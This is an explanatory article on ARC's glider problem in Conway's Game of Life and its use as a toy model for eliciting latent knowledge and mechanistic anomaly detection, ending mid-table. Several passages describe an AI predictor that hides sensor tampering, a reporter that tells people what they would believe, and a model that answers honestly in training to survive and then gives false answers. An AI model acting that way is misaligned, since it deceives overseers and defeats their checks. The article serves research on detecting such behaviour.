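# Finding gliders in the Game of Life: a toy problem for detecting when an AI's output has its usual reason

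## What is the glider problem, and what is it for?

The glider problem is a thought experiment about distinguishing two kinds of event that produce the same sensor readings. Scientists watch a simulated world through two sensors. Sometimes the second sensor fires exactly 100 steps after the first, usually because a small moving object called a glider has crossed both, but sometimes for another reason. The scientists want a procedure that identifies the cases caused by gliders, although they have never seen a glider and do not know the laws of the simulated world. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that does theoretical research on AI safety, described the problem in *Finding gliders in the game of life* in December 2022. He meant it as a simple model of a problem with AI systems that predict what a set of cameras will show. Such a system may predict a reassuring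 picture because all is well or because somebody will have interfered with the cameras, and a person who sees only the picture cannot tell which.

### The Game of Life and the glider

The simulated world is the Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Conway devised and which *Scientific American* introduced to the public in October 1970. Despite the name nobody plays it: someone chooses a starting position and the rules do the rest. The board is an infinite grid of square cells, each of them live or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones, and all cells change at the same moment:

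- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.
- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

A glider is a pattern of five live cells. Working the rules through by hand for four steps gives this, with # for a live cell:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
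. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At step 4, the glider has the same shape as at step 0, but it is one cell further right and one cell further down. In empty space this repeats forever, so a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps and takes 25 × 4 = 100 steps to move 25 cells. ConwayLife's *Glider*, an entry in an enthusiasts' wiki, credits the discovery to Richard Guy, who noticed one in 1969 while Conway's group was tracking another pattern by hand. Random starting grids often produce gliders. This matters in Christiano's version of the problem, where nobody places them on purpose.

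### The scientists and their two sensors

Christiano places two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. At every step each sensor records whether its cell is live or dead, so the scientists get only two strings of bits. The sensors are outside the grid, where no pattern of cells can damage them. Building them inside the game out of live cells would be more realistic, but Christiano judged that this would add a lot of complexity without changing the analysis.

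Suppose that A and B each fire (report a live cell) on 0.1% of steps. If they were independent, B would fire 100 steps after A on 0.001 × 0.001 of all steps, or 0.0001%. The scientists find that this event, which they call an A-B pattern, happens on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. B therefore fires 100 steps after one in ten of A's firings, compared with the one in a thousand expected by chance. Christiano chose these figures to illustrate the argument and ran no simulation, so they don't estimate how often gliders cross a real Life grid.

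The scientists see more A-B patterns than chance would produce, so they guess that something travels from A to B, and they call it a glider. They don't know that it is made of five live cells. Their guess explains most of the A-B patterns. But if coincidences keep occurring at the chance rate, about one A-B pattern in a hundred is a coincidence, and the scientists can't tell which ones are from the patterns alone.

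Next the scientists collect many sensor records and use them to train a generative model, a program that turns a string of random bits (the seed) into a plausible pair of sensor records. The model predicts well, and A-B patterns appear in its output as often as in the data. Christiano stipulates that the trained model uses the seed to fill a large grid with 10% of cells live, runs the grid for 1,000 steps under the rules of Life, and outputs the 1,000 bits that each sensor would report. On the figures above, A fires about once in an episode of that length, and roughly one episode in ten contains an A-B pattern.

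This model is convenient because it contains gliders, whatever they are, in the form in which they occur in the world. Christiano chose a simulated physics because hidden structure is easy to think about there. He wrote that he expected the same ideas to apply to messier AI systems, but the toy problem cannot confirm this.

A reader commented on the post to ask how the scientists could work out anything about cells without knowing the rules. Christiano replied that the scientists start out ignorant of the Game of Life but know how their model works. They can open the program and see a large array of bits that changes by a fixed rule, but they don't know what the bits stand for. He compared them with researchers who reason about activations, the numbers inside a neural network, without knowing how those numbers correspond to the world. He added that the scientists need not follow the resulting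 argument themselves, but their method has to look inside the model.

### The diamond in the vault

A glider detector has no practical use in itself, and Christiano admitted that he did not know why the scientists in his example cared so much about gliders. In the real application, the goal would be to recognise when humans are safe and happy, rather than when observations only look that way because of sensor tampering or a lying AI.

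ARC's standing example of this is an AI that guards a diamond. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a security system, the SmartVault, with so many moving parts that an AI has to operate it because no person could do it well. The AI uses a predictor, which takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera would record next. People rate such videos, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video they would rate highly. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One may stop a robber, while another may let the robber take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. The predicted videos look the same, so people would give them the same rating.

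More cameras would help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues wanted a better solution, partly because more cameras may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated plan, and partly because the owners would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. They looked to the predictor because, to predict correctly what a camera will show after somebody has tampered with it, the predictor has to take the tampering into account somewhere in its computation, and in that sense "knows" about it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it "knows" about the world, and not only what sensors would show or a human would observe.

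The obvious first approach is to add a question-answering part, a "reporter", to the predictor and train it to match people's answers. The training would use situations simple enough for people to be sure whether the diamond is there, in the hope that the reporter stays honest in situations they cannot follow. But two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would conclude from the video. Because the person is right on every labelled example, the two reporters give the same answers and training cannot distinguish them. They disagree only about tampering that would fool a person, and no person can reliably label those cases. Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse, because the human simulator copies them and so scores better than the direct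 translator.

To get better labels, Christiano and colleagues considered having a person plan the tampering and then label the result, since the planner knows what an onlooker would miss. A reporter could still pass by simulating a more thorough onlooker who checks for every trick that a human might think of. It would then miss a trick that exploits, say, some fact about transistors that no human knows. Giving the humans AI assistants to improve their understanding has a similar counterexample, because the predictor may have learned things that the assistants cannot explain with a comparable amount of computation. This worst-case reasoning establishes that labels do not guarantee that training will produce the honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that it is not obvious whether training would actually find the honest reporter or the one that simulates an onlooker, and they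 took that uncertainty as reason enough to look for another approach.

### "Is this for the normal reason?"

Near the end of their report, Christiano and colleagues listed the approaches they found most promising. The one that probably excited them most, though they admitted it was pretty vague, was to examine whether a reporter's answers are consistent because of how the predictor models the world or because the reporter makes them consistent. A year later Christiano had moved almost entirely to this approach. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Mark Xu, he proposed testing whether the diamond was appearing on camera for the normal reason, instead of training a reporter to say whether the diamond was there.

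The procedure starts from a set of cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. The model predicts these appearances in detail, across millions of pixels. Its predicted views from several cameras fit together, and the diamond stays put from frame to frame. Something in the computation must account for such specific predictions. Christiano wants a mechanistic explanation of why these particular weights, run on inputs of this kind, yield this pattern. He sets aside the teleological explanation, which is that the model predicts stable diamonds because training fitted it to a world with stable diamonds in it. If the mechanistic explanation is that cameras keep picking up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms, then that is the normal reason, and for each new case one checks whether it still applies.

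Christiano tries this out on a heist that takes place between two frames of video. A robber studies the diamond and replaces it with a fake that reflects light in the same way. The picture looks the same, but the usual explanation no longer fits because the atoms did not stay where they were. Tampering with the camera breaks the explanation at a different point, since the camera no longer picks up the reflected light. On Christiano's account, even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the test. Atoms normally hold their arrangement because small disturbances cannot shift them, but here somebody engineered a huge disturbance to end in the same arrangement. If a robber did something that left the diamond on camera for the normal reason, Christiano suggests that one might plausibly define that as not stealing it.

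The test is attractive because the people who run it do not have to label any cases of tampering or imagine how it would be done. They still need training cases in which the appearance is genuine, and a precise notion of "explanation", which Christiano said ARC did not yet have.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Christiano calls the general task mechanistic anomaly detection. Let f be a function that takes an input and returns a number. One can think of it as an AI model together with some property of its output, such as whether the diamond appears safe. On a training set D the value of f varies around its mean, E[f]. Now a new input x* arrives. How much of the deviation

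f(x*) − E[f]

is due to the reasons that explain the variation of f on D, and how much to new ones?

In the glider problem, the input is the model's random seed. Let f be 1 if the output contains an A-B pattern that starts at a chosen step, and 0 otherwise. E[f] is 0.0001, the 0.01% from above. Every seed that gives the pattern has the same deviation from this mean, 0.9999, so a glider and a coincidence can differ only in where the deviation comes from.

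Ordinary anomaly detection looks for inputs that are unusual in themselves. Suppose a starting grid has an extremely dense clump of live cells in a far corner, while a glider crosses from A to B as usual. An ordinary anomaly detector may well flag this grid, but a mechanistic one should not. Now suppose the starting grid is unremarkable, but one glider passes A and a different glider happens to reach B 100 steps later. The mechanistic detector should flag this case, and the ordinary one should not.

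The same test might catch a model that misbehaves on purpose. Christiano imagines a model that predicts accurately during training because it has concluded that it must do so to survive, then starts giving false answers once people rely on it. The same parts of the model would produce its honest and false answers but, he hopes, through different mechanisms. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Xu, described the aim as detecting bad behaviour without having to know exactly what it looks like. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) applies the term to language models, describing a signal that flags unusual episodes without anyone having to understand all of a model's reasoning. Both descriptions include the idea of an alarm, but neither mentions dividing the deviation f(x*) − E[f] among its reasons.

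### From the vault to the gliders

The ELK report came out in December 2021. Christiano's post on anomaly detection is dated 25 November 2022 on the Alignment Forum (paulfchristiano, 2022). In the comments, he wrote that he had just reread an appendix of the report, on "narrow elicitation", and found it quite similar to the new approach. The appendix already described the need for a way to distinguish the expected causal history behind a reassuring picture from other histories that would produce the same picture. He said that between the report and the post, ARC had explored simpler options that did not require solving philosophical problems, and had given up on them. The glider post is dated 1 December 2022 in LessWrong's *Cellular automata*.

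ARC's November post already included a Game of Life example among several toy problems that Christiano suggested for experiments. The grid is 100 by 100, with sensors at (25, 25) and (75, 75), so a glider takes 200 steps to get from one to the other. An agent can act on the grid by inserting gliders at its edge. In the training examples, whenever the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled between them. The task is to distinguish this from two separate gliders hitting the sensors 200 steps apart. With a working detector, one could choose actions that clear the debris from the path and send a single glider along it. This version is closer to the vault than the December one because it has an agent with a goal and an easy way to fake success. The December version has no agent and uses only random starting grids.

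Christiano did not regard the November toys as hard cases of ELK. He saw very little reason to expect a human simulator to be easier to learn than a direct translator in such small worlds, so simply training a classifier to tell the cases apart should work. Solving them with mechanistic anomaly detection seemed much less trivial to him, and he thought such a solution was fairly likely to generalise to harder cases.

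## How does explaining a correlation yield a glider detector?

The scientists need to know why A-B patterns are common in their model so that they can judge a new case. Running the model many times and counting the patterns would give them the rate, but not the reason for it. Christiano therefore looks for a heuristic argument, a non-rigorous derivation of the rate that treats quantities as independent until someone gives a reason to link them.

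*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) illustrates this kind of reasoning with prime numbers. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, there should be about N/ln²N pairs of primes x and x + 2 up to N, and so infinitely many in all. The same reasoning gives infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, which is wrong, and the estimate has to be revised once someone notices that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Similarly, a glider in the Game of Life links two events that a first estimate treats as unrelated.

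### Treating every cell as independent

The crudest argument about the model asks only how likely a cell is to be alive at each step. Suppose that a fraction p of cells are live, independently of one another. Under the rules of Life, exactly two live neighbours keep a live cell alive, and exactly three make any cell live. There are 28 ways to choose two neighbours out of eight and 56 ways to choose three, so the next fraction is

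28p³(1−p)⁶ + 56p³(1−p)⁵

If 10% of cells start out live, the formula gives a density of about 4.8% after one step, 0.7% after two, and 0.003% after three (Christiano's rounder figures for the first two steps are 5% and 0.75%). For small p the formula is close to 84p³, so the density shrinks by a larger factor at each step. After the fourth step, only about two cells in a trillion would be live.

The first of these figures is exact, because the starting cells are independent. The later ones are far too low, because after one step the live cells are clumped, and a cell in a clump is more likely to have the live neighbours it needs. For instance, four live cells in a square have three live neighbours each and stay alive until something hits them, but the same four cells scattered over the grid, as the formula assumes, would all die on the next step. Life enthusiasts call the debris left by a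 random start *ash*. LifeWiki's *Soup* gives its density as about 2.87% for starting grids with 25% to 50% of cells live, a range that does not include Christiano's 10%.

Reia and Kinouchi (2014), in *Conway's game of life is a near-critical metastable state in the multiverse*, confirmed that the independence argument fails because of the grid's geometry. They derived the same formula, which predicts that a grid dies out if it starts below about 19% live cells and settles at 37% if it starts above. Their simulations matched the formula when each cell was given eight randomly chosen neighbours at every step, but on an ordinary grid the density settled near 3%. The independence argument can therefore give a density that is too high or too low, and at Christiano's starting density it wrongly predicts an empty grid.

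Christiano accepts these errors because they do not matter for his purpose. The argument uses only one number per step, the chance that a cell is live, and includes nothing that connects one cell with another. Its estimate of the chance that A fires and B fires 100 steps later is therefore the product of the two separate chances. Correcting the density would not help, because the estimate would still be the rate expected if A and B were independent.

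### Adding the glider

To explain the rest, Christiano adds a sequence of events that can produce an A-B pattern:

- The five cells of a glider appear in the starting grid, with a probability of about 0.004% per cell.
- The glider meets nothing on its way. The independence argument makes this fairly likely, since it predicts that the grid soon empties.
- If the glider is on the diagonal through A and B, the rules of Life take it past A and, 100 steps later, past B.

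He concludes that A-B patterns should occur on about 0.004% of steps, which is forty times the chance rate but less than half of the 0.01% he stipulated. His estimate leaves out gliders that form after the start, which biases it downward, and underestimates the ash in their way, which biases it upward.

Christiano does not derive the 0.004%. It likely comes from counting the four shapes, or phases, of a glider travelling in a given direction. The five live cells of each phase appear together with probability 0.1⁵, so the total is 4 × 0.1⁵ = 0.00004, or 0.004%. This leaves out the other four cells in the 3×3 box that contains each phase. Requiring them to be empty multiplies the result by 0.9⁴, giving 0.0026%. Also requiring the surrounding ring of 16 cells to be empty lowers it to about 0.0005%.

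The units also change, from 0.004% per cell in the first step of the argument to 0.004% per time step in the conclusion. For each phase, five starting positions would make A fire at a given time step, because any of the glider's five live cells can be the one that lands on A. Treating the two rates as equal counts only one of these positions, and counting all five would multiply the estimate by five. None of this affects the method, but the 0.004% is only a rough guess even within the thought experiment.

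### Checking a new case

The argument can now serve as a detector. It requires that a glider appears and that nothing gets in its way, and both conditions are facts about particular cells in the model's grid. Given the seed behind a new A-B pattern, a program can fill the grid, look for the five cells of a glider placed to reach A at the right step, then run the grid and check that the path is clear. If both conditions hold, the argument captures this instance of the pattern, and the detector reports a glider. If one glider passes A and hits debris while a second happens to reach B on time, the first condition holds but the second fails, so the detector does not report a glider.

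In this example, the scientists could read the argument and work out that a glider is a pattern of five cells. Christiano does not want to rely on that, because he calls "understand" a slippery word and doubts that this step would work for models with trillions of parameters. Checking the conditions doesn't require this understanding, as long as a program can find the argument and test whether it holds.

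Testing whether the argument captures a particular case is easy here because the argument consists of two events that either happen or don't. A general heuristic argument may be a long calculation with no such events, so it is less clear what capturing a particular case would mean. ARC was tentatively optimistic that this could be worked out, and thought it possible at least for cumulant propagation, a scheme it had developed for such arguments.

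### Gliders, coincidences and acorns

A better argument would include other ways for an A-B pattern to arise. Christiano imagines one with three:

- A glider travels from A to B, with probability 0.004%.
- A and B both fire by coincidence, with probability 0.0001%.
- An acorn appears between the sensors and sets off both as it expands, with probability 0.000001%.

An acorn is a pattern of seven live cells that grows and changes for 5,206 steps and leaves 633 live cells, according to LifeWiki's *Acorn*. Christiano was not sure that an acorn could cause an A-B pattern, but he chose it because it was easier to describe than the real third item on the list.

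The fuller argument is a worse glider detector because it also captures coincidences and acorns. The scientists need to remove these, but the argument is a long series of deductions about a program, and no part of it is labeled "glider". They know only that gliders, whatever they are, account for most of what they noticed.

Coincidences are the easier of the two to remove. On Christiano's figures they make up about 2.4% of all A-B patterns, too many to ignore. But the scientists can ask for an explanation of the correlation instead, meaning the excess of A-B patterns over the chance rate. Coincidences add nothing to this excess. What remains is 0.004% from gliders and 0.000001% from acorns, so gliders explain about 99.975% of the correlation and acorns about 0.025%. (Christiano uses rounder numbers at this point, 99.99% and 0.01%.)

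The scientists can also be more specific about what a glider does. If they have noticed, for example, that A-B patterns are more common when the sensors are otherwise quiet, they can require the argument to explain that too. Christiano doubts that such additions would ever exclude everything except gliders. If the sensors were part of the grid, somebody could in principle build a machine out of live cells to convince the scientists that a glider was there, and such machines would account for a vanishingly small part of the correlation.

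The scientists set a threshold for the share of the training-set correlation that an explanation must account for. If the threshold is 99.9%, they can leave acorns out, because an argument without them still explains 99.975% of the correlation. They can't leave out gliders, because acorns alone explain almost nothing. With a threshold of 99.99%, an argument without acorns falls short, so every acceptable argument must include them. This stricter threshold makes the detector more lenient, because an A-B pattern produced by an acorn then passes as a glider.

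| What produced the new A-B pattern | Share of the training correlation | Result at 99.9% | Result at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glider | 99.975% | passes | passes |
| Acorn | 0.025% | flagged | passes |
| Coincidence | none | flagged | flagged |

These results are arithmetic on Christiano's illustrative figures. They also treat his list as complete, although 0.004% is only about 40% of the correlation he stipulated. The simple glider argument would therefore fail either threshold if the scientists applied it to their data. A real application would need a far more accurate explanation before it could drop parts.

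### Which argument to use

Many arguments meet the threshold, only some of which include acorns. Christiano considers two ways to use them. The first is to search for the simplest argument that explains enough of the correlation and hope it leaves acorns out. This was ARC's original idea. He still thought it better than other ways of steering a reporter towards honesty, but he did not believe it would always work. A general statement that happens to cover both gliders and acorns could be simpler than one about gliders alone.

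The second way is to search for any argument that explains enough of the correlation on the training set but does not capture the new case. If one exists, the detector flags the new case as possibly not a glider. ARC chose this rule, which does not require the right argument to be the simplest. At the 99.9% threshold, the detector flags an acorn because an argument that leaves out acorns still explains enough of the correlation, however complicated that argument is.

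The appendix to ARC's post on anomaly detection states the rule more formally for the diamond in the vault. Suppose that the diamond can appear safe for N separate reasons, with probabilities p₁, …, p_N on the training set. Some of these reasons may be bad, such as sensor tampering, and nobody knows which. But if the people who assembled the training set were careful, they may be confident that the bad reasons make up no more than a small share ε of the total. A set of reasons S is "plausibly good" if

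(sum of p_k over the reasons k in S) ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N)

With a threshold of 99.9%, ε is 0.1%. For a new input x on which the diamond appears safe, the rule computes

score(x) = the minimum, over all plausibly good sets S, of the share of the effect on x that S explains

If the score is low, at least one plausibly good set of reasons fails to explain the new case, so the rule treats the diamond's appearance as suspect. This rule is deliberately pessimistic. The true set of good reasons is one of the plausibly good sets, so if they all explain the new case, the true set does too.

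When a single reason k is behind the new case, the score is 0 if k makes up at most ε of the training effect, since one can then drop k and keep everything else. Otherwise the score is 1. A good ε is therefore at least the combined share of all bad reasons, but smaller than the share of any good reason the detector should accept.

Real explanations will not divide so neatly into separate parts. ARC's proposal replaces the sets with sub-explanations, which keep some of an explanation's mechanisms and drop others, and takes the minimum over all sub-explanations that account for at least 1 − ε of the training effect. ARC was quite optimistic about this extension. In his interview with Filan, Mark Xu said he expected a program to contain layers of constantly interacting mechanisms, rather than, say, seven distinct ones he could count. It is harder to define what dropping one of those interacting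 mechanisms means than to drop a term from a sum.

In Xu's example, a camera and a scale both report whether a diamond is present. During training they usually agree because there is a diamond, but once in a thousand cases, say, random noise sets off both. Assuming that this never happens would lose about a thousandth of the explanation of the training data, but all of the explanation of a new case in which noise did set off both sensors. Xu proposes being suspicious whenever an assumption loses so little of the explanation on the training set and so much on the case at hand.

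### Two sources of false alarms

The rule can also flag ordinary cases. ARC gives the example of an effect with a billion equally important causes, perhaps a billion kinds of object permanence, and an ε of one in a billion. Suppose that on a new input the diamond appears safe because of kind number 79,927,168. Dropping this kind, or any other single kind, loses exactly one billionth of the training effect. The rule allows that loss, so it flags this harmless input just as it would flag tampering.

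ARC considered this problem mild and manageable. A smaller ε would help, but ε still has to cover the bad reasons, so the training set would have to contain even less tampering. Another remedy is to have the AI propose plans whose reasons for success are distributed more like the normal ones. Xu gave Filan a rough estimate for a simpler detector, which accepts every mechanism that occurred in training and flags all others. If the training set has a million examples and new cases come from the same source, about one new case in a million should be a false alarm, because any mechanism much more common than that would already have turned up in training.

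The other source of false alarms is more damaging. Let X be some event that has nothing to do with gliders, such as a few particular cells in a far corner being live at the start. The argument "sometimes a glider appears and travels from A to B" can be split in two:

- Sometimes X happens, and a glider appears and travels from A to B.
- Sometimes X does not happen, and a glider appears and travels from A to B.

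For a new case with a normal glider, we can choose an X that is true in this case but rare in general. The second half of the argument then explains nearly all of the training correlation but does not capture the new case, so the rule flags the case.

Such an X always exists. With 10% of cells live, four particular cells are all live in 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, of starting grids. For any new grid, we can pick four live cells far from the glider's path and let X be the event that these four are live. The half of the argument that covers grids where X is false still explains 99.99% of the correlation, which is above the 99.9% threshold. If the threshold were higher, we could pick more cells. This version of the rule therefore counts every input as an anomaly, so the detector is useless.

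Ordinary logic allows the split. A mathematician may prove that Y is common by proving that X is common and that X implies Y, even if the proof that X implies Y never uses X. ARC answers that choosing a sub-explanation must be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can arbitrarily label any case good or bad. Searching for the simplest argument might avoid the problem, since the split makes the argument longer, but ARC preferred to rule it out through the structure of the arguments and suggested two ways to do so.

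One response is to change what counts as capture. The second half of the split argument assumes that X does not happen, but its reasoning about the glider doesn't depend on that assumption. Perhaps the argument should therefore count as capturing cases where X does happen too. The new glider would then pass. A detector built this way must identify which assumptions an argument depends on.

The other way is for the scientists to find one argument that explains the training data and search only its parts, rather than every argument that explains the data. If the four cells in the corner don't appear in the original argument, then an argument that includes them should not count as one of its parts. Acorns can still be removed, because they appear in the original as a separate way to produce the pattern. The result depends heavily on how finely the original argument divides its cases. If it had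 a separate reason for gliders from each starting cell, dropping one starting cell would be legitimate, and the problem of the billion equal causes would return.

Christiano thought both remedies were plausible but did not prove either. A proof would first need exact definitions of "capture" and of a part of an argument. Christiano and colleagues had run into a related problem in their paper on the presumption of independence. They wanted an irrelevant argument to leave an estimate unchanged, but could state this requirement only informally and knew of no estimation method that met it along with their other requirements.

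## Can the method recognise a glider that was made in an unusual way?

A glider gun is a pattern that keeps emitting gliders. Gosper's glider gun, the first discovered according to Ghassaei (2020), releases a glider every 30 steps. If such a gun formed in the model's grid and pointed along the diagonal through A and B, it could produce about thirty A-B patterns in an episode of 1,000 steps. Each would come from a real glider with the usual five cells, but ARC's glider post concludes that the method described so far would probably flag them all.

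The scientists' explanation covers where a glider came from as well as how it moved. It starts with five live cells in the random starting grid, so it doesn't cover the gun's gliders, which form later. A fuller explanation would include gliders that form from random debris, but it could still leave out guns. The standard form of Gosper's gun has 36 live cells, and at 10% density the probability that 36 particular cells all start live is 0.1³⁶. Guns therefore contribute almost nothing to the training correlation, so the rule can drop them, as it drops acorns, and flag their gliders.

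Christiano considered this an appropriate verdict for an anomaly detector, but the scientists wanted a glider detector. If they had examples of gliders from guns, they could add them to the training set and accept only explanations that also capture them. But they may have no trustworthy examples. Perhaps guns appear only in worlds with complex AI systems, which could also tamper with the sensors and fool the people who label the data.

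### A foiled theft

The same difficulty arises with the diamond in the vault. The appendix to ARC's post on anomaly detection gives three ways in which the diamond can appear safe, both on camera and on a pressure plate underneath it:

- **No theft:** nobody tries to steal the diamond.
- **Foiled theft:** somebody tries, and a clever defence stops them.
- **Tampering:** a robber takes the diamond and makes the sensors show their usual readings.

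Suppose nobody attempted a robbery in the training set. The diamond then looks safe because nobody tried to steal it, and an explanation can leave out both clever defences and tampering. ARC thought its method could probably tell a foiled theft from tampering, but feared that it could also tell a foiled theft from no theft. The method would then flag a creative new defence as suspicious, just as it would flag a faked picture.

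Such a detector would still have uses. ARC pointed out that with one, an AI could carry out plans too complicated for any human to understand, as long as the diamond appeared on camera for the normal reason. For a model that misbehaves on purpose, it may be enough to flag every unfamiliar situation and have people check it. ELK requires more, because the owners need to know whether the diamond is there even in situations unlike the training set. They can't learn this from a detector that rejects both foiled thefts and tampering.

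In a comment on ARC's post, Vaniver argued that in important cases we typically want something done for an unusual reason. For example, a new cancer drug cannot cure patients for the normal reason if there are no earlier cures to compare it with. Vaniver allowed that there might still be a normal reason for a patient to count as healthy, but thought this might not help with a task like designing a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure around a star that collects its energy.

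Christiano replied that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason, but need not remain healthy for the normal reason. He was more confident in the general direction of research than in ARC's remedy for this problem. He thought the simpler case, where new situations resemble the old ones, was already hard and useful, and he doubted that anyone could say much about the harder case before solving the simpler one. His distinction answers the cancer example if a detector can separate a patient's health from its cause. It helps less with the Dyson sphere example, because nobody has a training set of pictures of working Dyson spheres.

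### Choosing a link in the causal chain

Researchers had discussed this kind of problem before ARC took it up. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky also used an example with patients in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (2016). He asked how an AI that sees healthy patients only as pixels from a webcam could acquire a goal about the patients themselves.

Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, a longer treatment on the same website, uses strawberries as its example. A strawberry grows on a farm, one person puts it on a pedestal, and another person sees it and presses a button to label it as a strawberry. The AI should learn the concept "strawberry", but concepts based on other steps in this causal chain also fit the labels. It might learn "objects which come from strawberry farms", which is too far upstream, or "anything that gets the button pressed",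 which is too far downstream and includes convincing plastic strawberries.

Arbital mainly warned against learning a concept too far downstream, because a concept close to the button also predicts the labeller's errors, as the human simulator does. A glider gun exposes the opposite weakness, since the basic method takes in the whole chain, including how the glider arose, and a change at the start makes the rest fail. Arbital described a similarly cautious approach, in which an AI that had only seen supermarket strawberries would go back to the same supermarket for the same brand.

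### The latest common cause

With one sensor, ARC saw no way to single out one cause in the chain, because the normal reason for that sensor to fire includes everything that led up to it. With two sensors, one can look for causes that both firings share. A glider that crosses both sensors is a common cause, as are the gun that emitted it and whatever formed the gun, but the glider is the latest of these. Christiano therefore proposed defining a glider as the *latest common cause* of the two firings.

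To turn this into a test, he added two conditions to the earlier search. For a new case x in which A fires and B fires 100 steps later, the search considers only explanations that do all of the following:

1. They account for enough of the A-B correlation on the training set.
2. They explain why A fires in x.
3. They explain why B fires in x.

If any of these explanations fails to capture the A-B correlation in x, the detector flags x as possibly not a glider.

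It helps to separate what makes each sensor fire from what makes them fire together. *Variance* measures how much a quantity varies from case to case, and *covariance* measures how much two quantities vary together. On Christiano's figures, the covariance of the two sensors, with B read 100 steps after A, is

Cov(A, B) = 0.0001 − 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000099

The scientists want to explain the correlation between sensors A and B. Let G be 1 if a glider crosses from A to B and 0 otherwise. If a crossing glider sets off both sensors and everything else sets them off independently, Cov(A, B) is approximately Var(G), because only the presence or absence of a crossing glider makes the sensors vary together.

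ARC's appendix writes an explanation as a list of links and applies the test to the diamond. For a glider gun, the corresponding links would be:

- random start → glider
- gun → glider
- glider → A fires
- glider → B fires
- Var(glider) → Cov(A, B)

Under the old rule, the search could drop "gun → glider" with almost no loss and so flag the gun's gliders. Under the new rule, the search has to keep this link, because an explanation without it can't account for A or B firing in the new case. The search also has to keep "Var(glider) → Cov(A, B)", which accounts for nearly all of the training correlation. An explanation with both links accounts for the A-B pattern in the new case, so the gun's glider is not flagged.

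Suppose that one glider hits A and a separate glider hits B 100 steps later. An explanation can attribute each firing to a different glider and still attribute the training correlation to gliders that cross both sensors. This explanation meets all three conditions but gives no reason why A and B should fire together in this case, so the detector flags the case.

Tampering is harder to handle, because a robber who tampers with both the camera and the pressure plate is a common cause of both readings. ARC proposes keeping the links from the robber to each sensor but dropping the link from Var(robber tampers) to Cov(camera, plate). The explanation loses almost nothing on the training set, where tampering is rare or absent. It still accounts for each false reading but not for their agreement, so the detector flags the case. A foiled theft passes for the same reason as the gun's glider, since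 no acceptable explanation can drop the link from "diamond safe" to the agreement of the sensors.

This works only if the explanation treats a glider the same way wherever it came from. If the explanation had one variance link for gliders from random starts and another for gliders from guns, the search could drop the second link and flag gliders from guns again. Christiano hoped that any good explanation would contain the general claim that a glider which passes A and meets no debris goes on to B. The rules of Life carry every glider forward in the same way, but he had no proof that the explanation would use the general claim instead of a separate claim for each origin.

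A more basic problem is that a correlation normally describes many cases, but the test needs the correlation in a single case. We can multiply the sensors' deviations from their means in that case, but whenever both sensors fire the product is 0.999 × 0.999, or about 0.998, whether a glider or a coincidence set them off. The test needs a way to divide that number among the reasons for the correlation. Here too ARC was hopeful only about cumulant propagation, which carries statistics such as means and covariances through a computation one step at a time. Christiano wrote that ARC could not evaluate the proposal concretely and was not sure it would work. One of ARC's researchers reported in a later overview of its research that nobody had yet turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

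### Which gliders would count?

Assuming that the details could be worked out, Christiano speculated about five cases in ARC's glider post:

- **Two gliders, one for each sensor: not a glider.** Separate explanations of the two firings leave out any connection between them.
- **A glider that passes A and crashes, after which a new glider forms nearby and heads for B: not a glider.** The usual argument requires a clear path, and here the path was blocked.
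- **A glider that hits debris and starts to fall apart, then hits more debris and recovers: probably not a glider.** A full explanation might include such recoveries, but one could almost certainly separate them from ordinary crossings and drop them. They would count only if they made up more of the training correlation than the threshold allows one to drop. Christiano did not expect this of any particular type of crash, unless it was very common or there was some systematic reason why many types of crash let gliders survive without changing their travel time.
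- **A glider from a gun or another unusual source: hopefully a glider.** This depends on the latest-common-cause test.
- **A glider that gets through only because machinery clears the debris ahead of it: hopefully a glider.** This depends on the same test, and also on what the scientists ask the explanation to cover. If they ask why B fires exactly 100 steps after A, the answer is still the glider's speed, although the clear path has an unusual cause.

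The crash that produces a new glider shows that "latest common cause" is only a rough name for the test. The original glider set off A and, through the crash, led to the firing of B, so it is a common cause of both. It fails the test because its influence reached B by an unusual route. It still fails even if the new glider looks exactly like the old one. The method cannot identify a glider by its material, because even an undisturbed glider consists of different cells as it moves. It relies instead on the process that carries the pattern from one place to the next.

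### Five strawberries

Christiano tried the method on something more familiar, a strawberry. Yudkowsky had often discussed how to get a very capable AI to put one on a plate. Christiano wanted to be able to check that a plan would put a real strawberry there, even if the plan involved a military campaign to protect a convoy carrying the world's last strawberry, and even if an equally complicated plan could deliver a perfect fake.

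The correlation to explain is that a strawberry's shape, red colour, green stem, seeds and flavour tend to be observed together. In ARC's example, an AI has a detailed physical model and a probability distribution over the world's starting states. That distribution already contains strawberries, or strawberry seeds with the right genes. A strawberry's physical properties usually persist and produce the familiar observations. An object counts as a strawberry if every explanation of at least 99.9999% of the training correlation also captures that object.

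| Object on the plate | Verdict | Where it departs from the normal explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation from a laboratory | Not a strawberry | Other physical properties produce the look and flavour |
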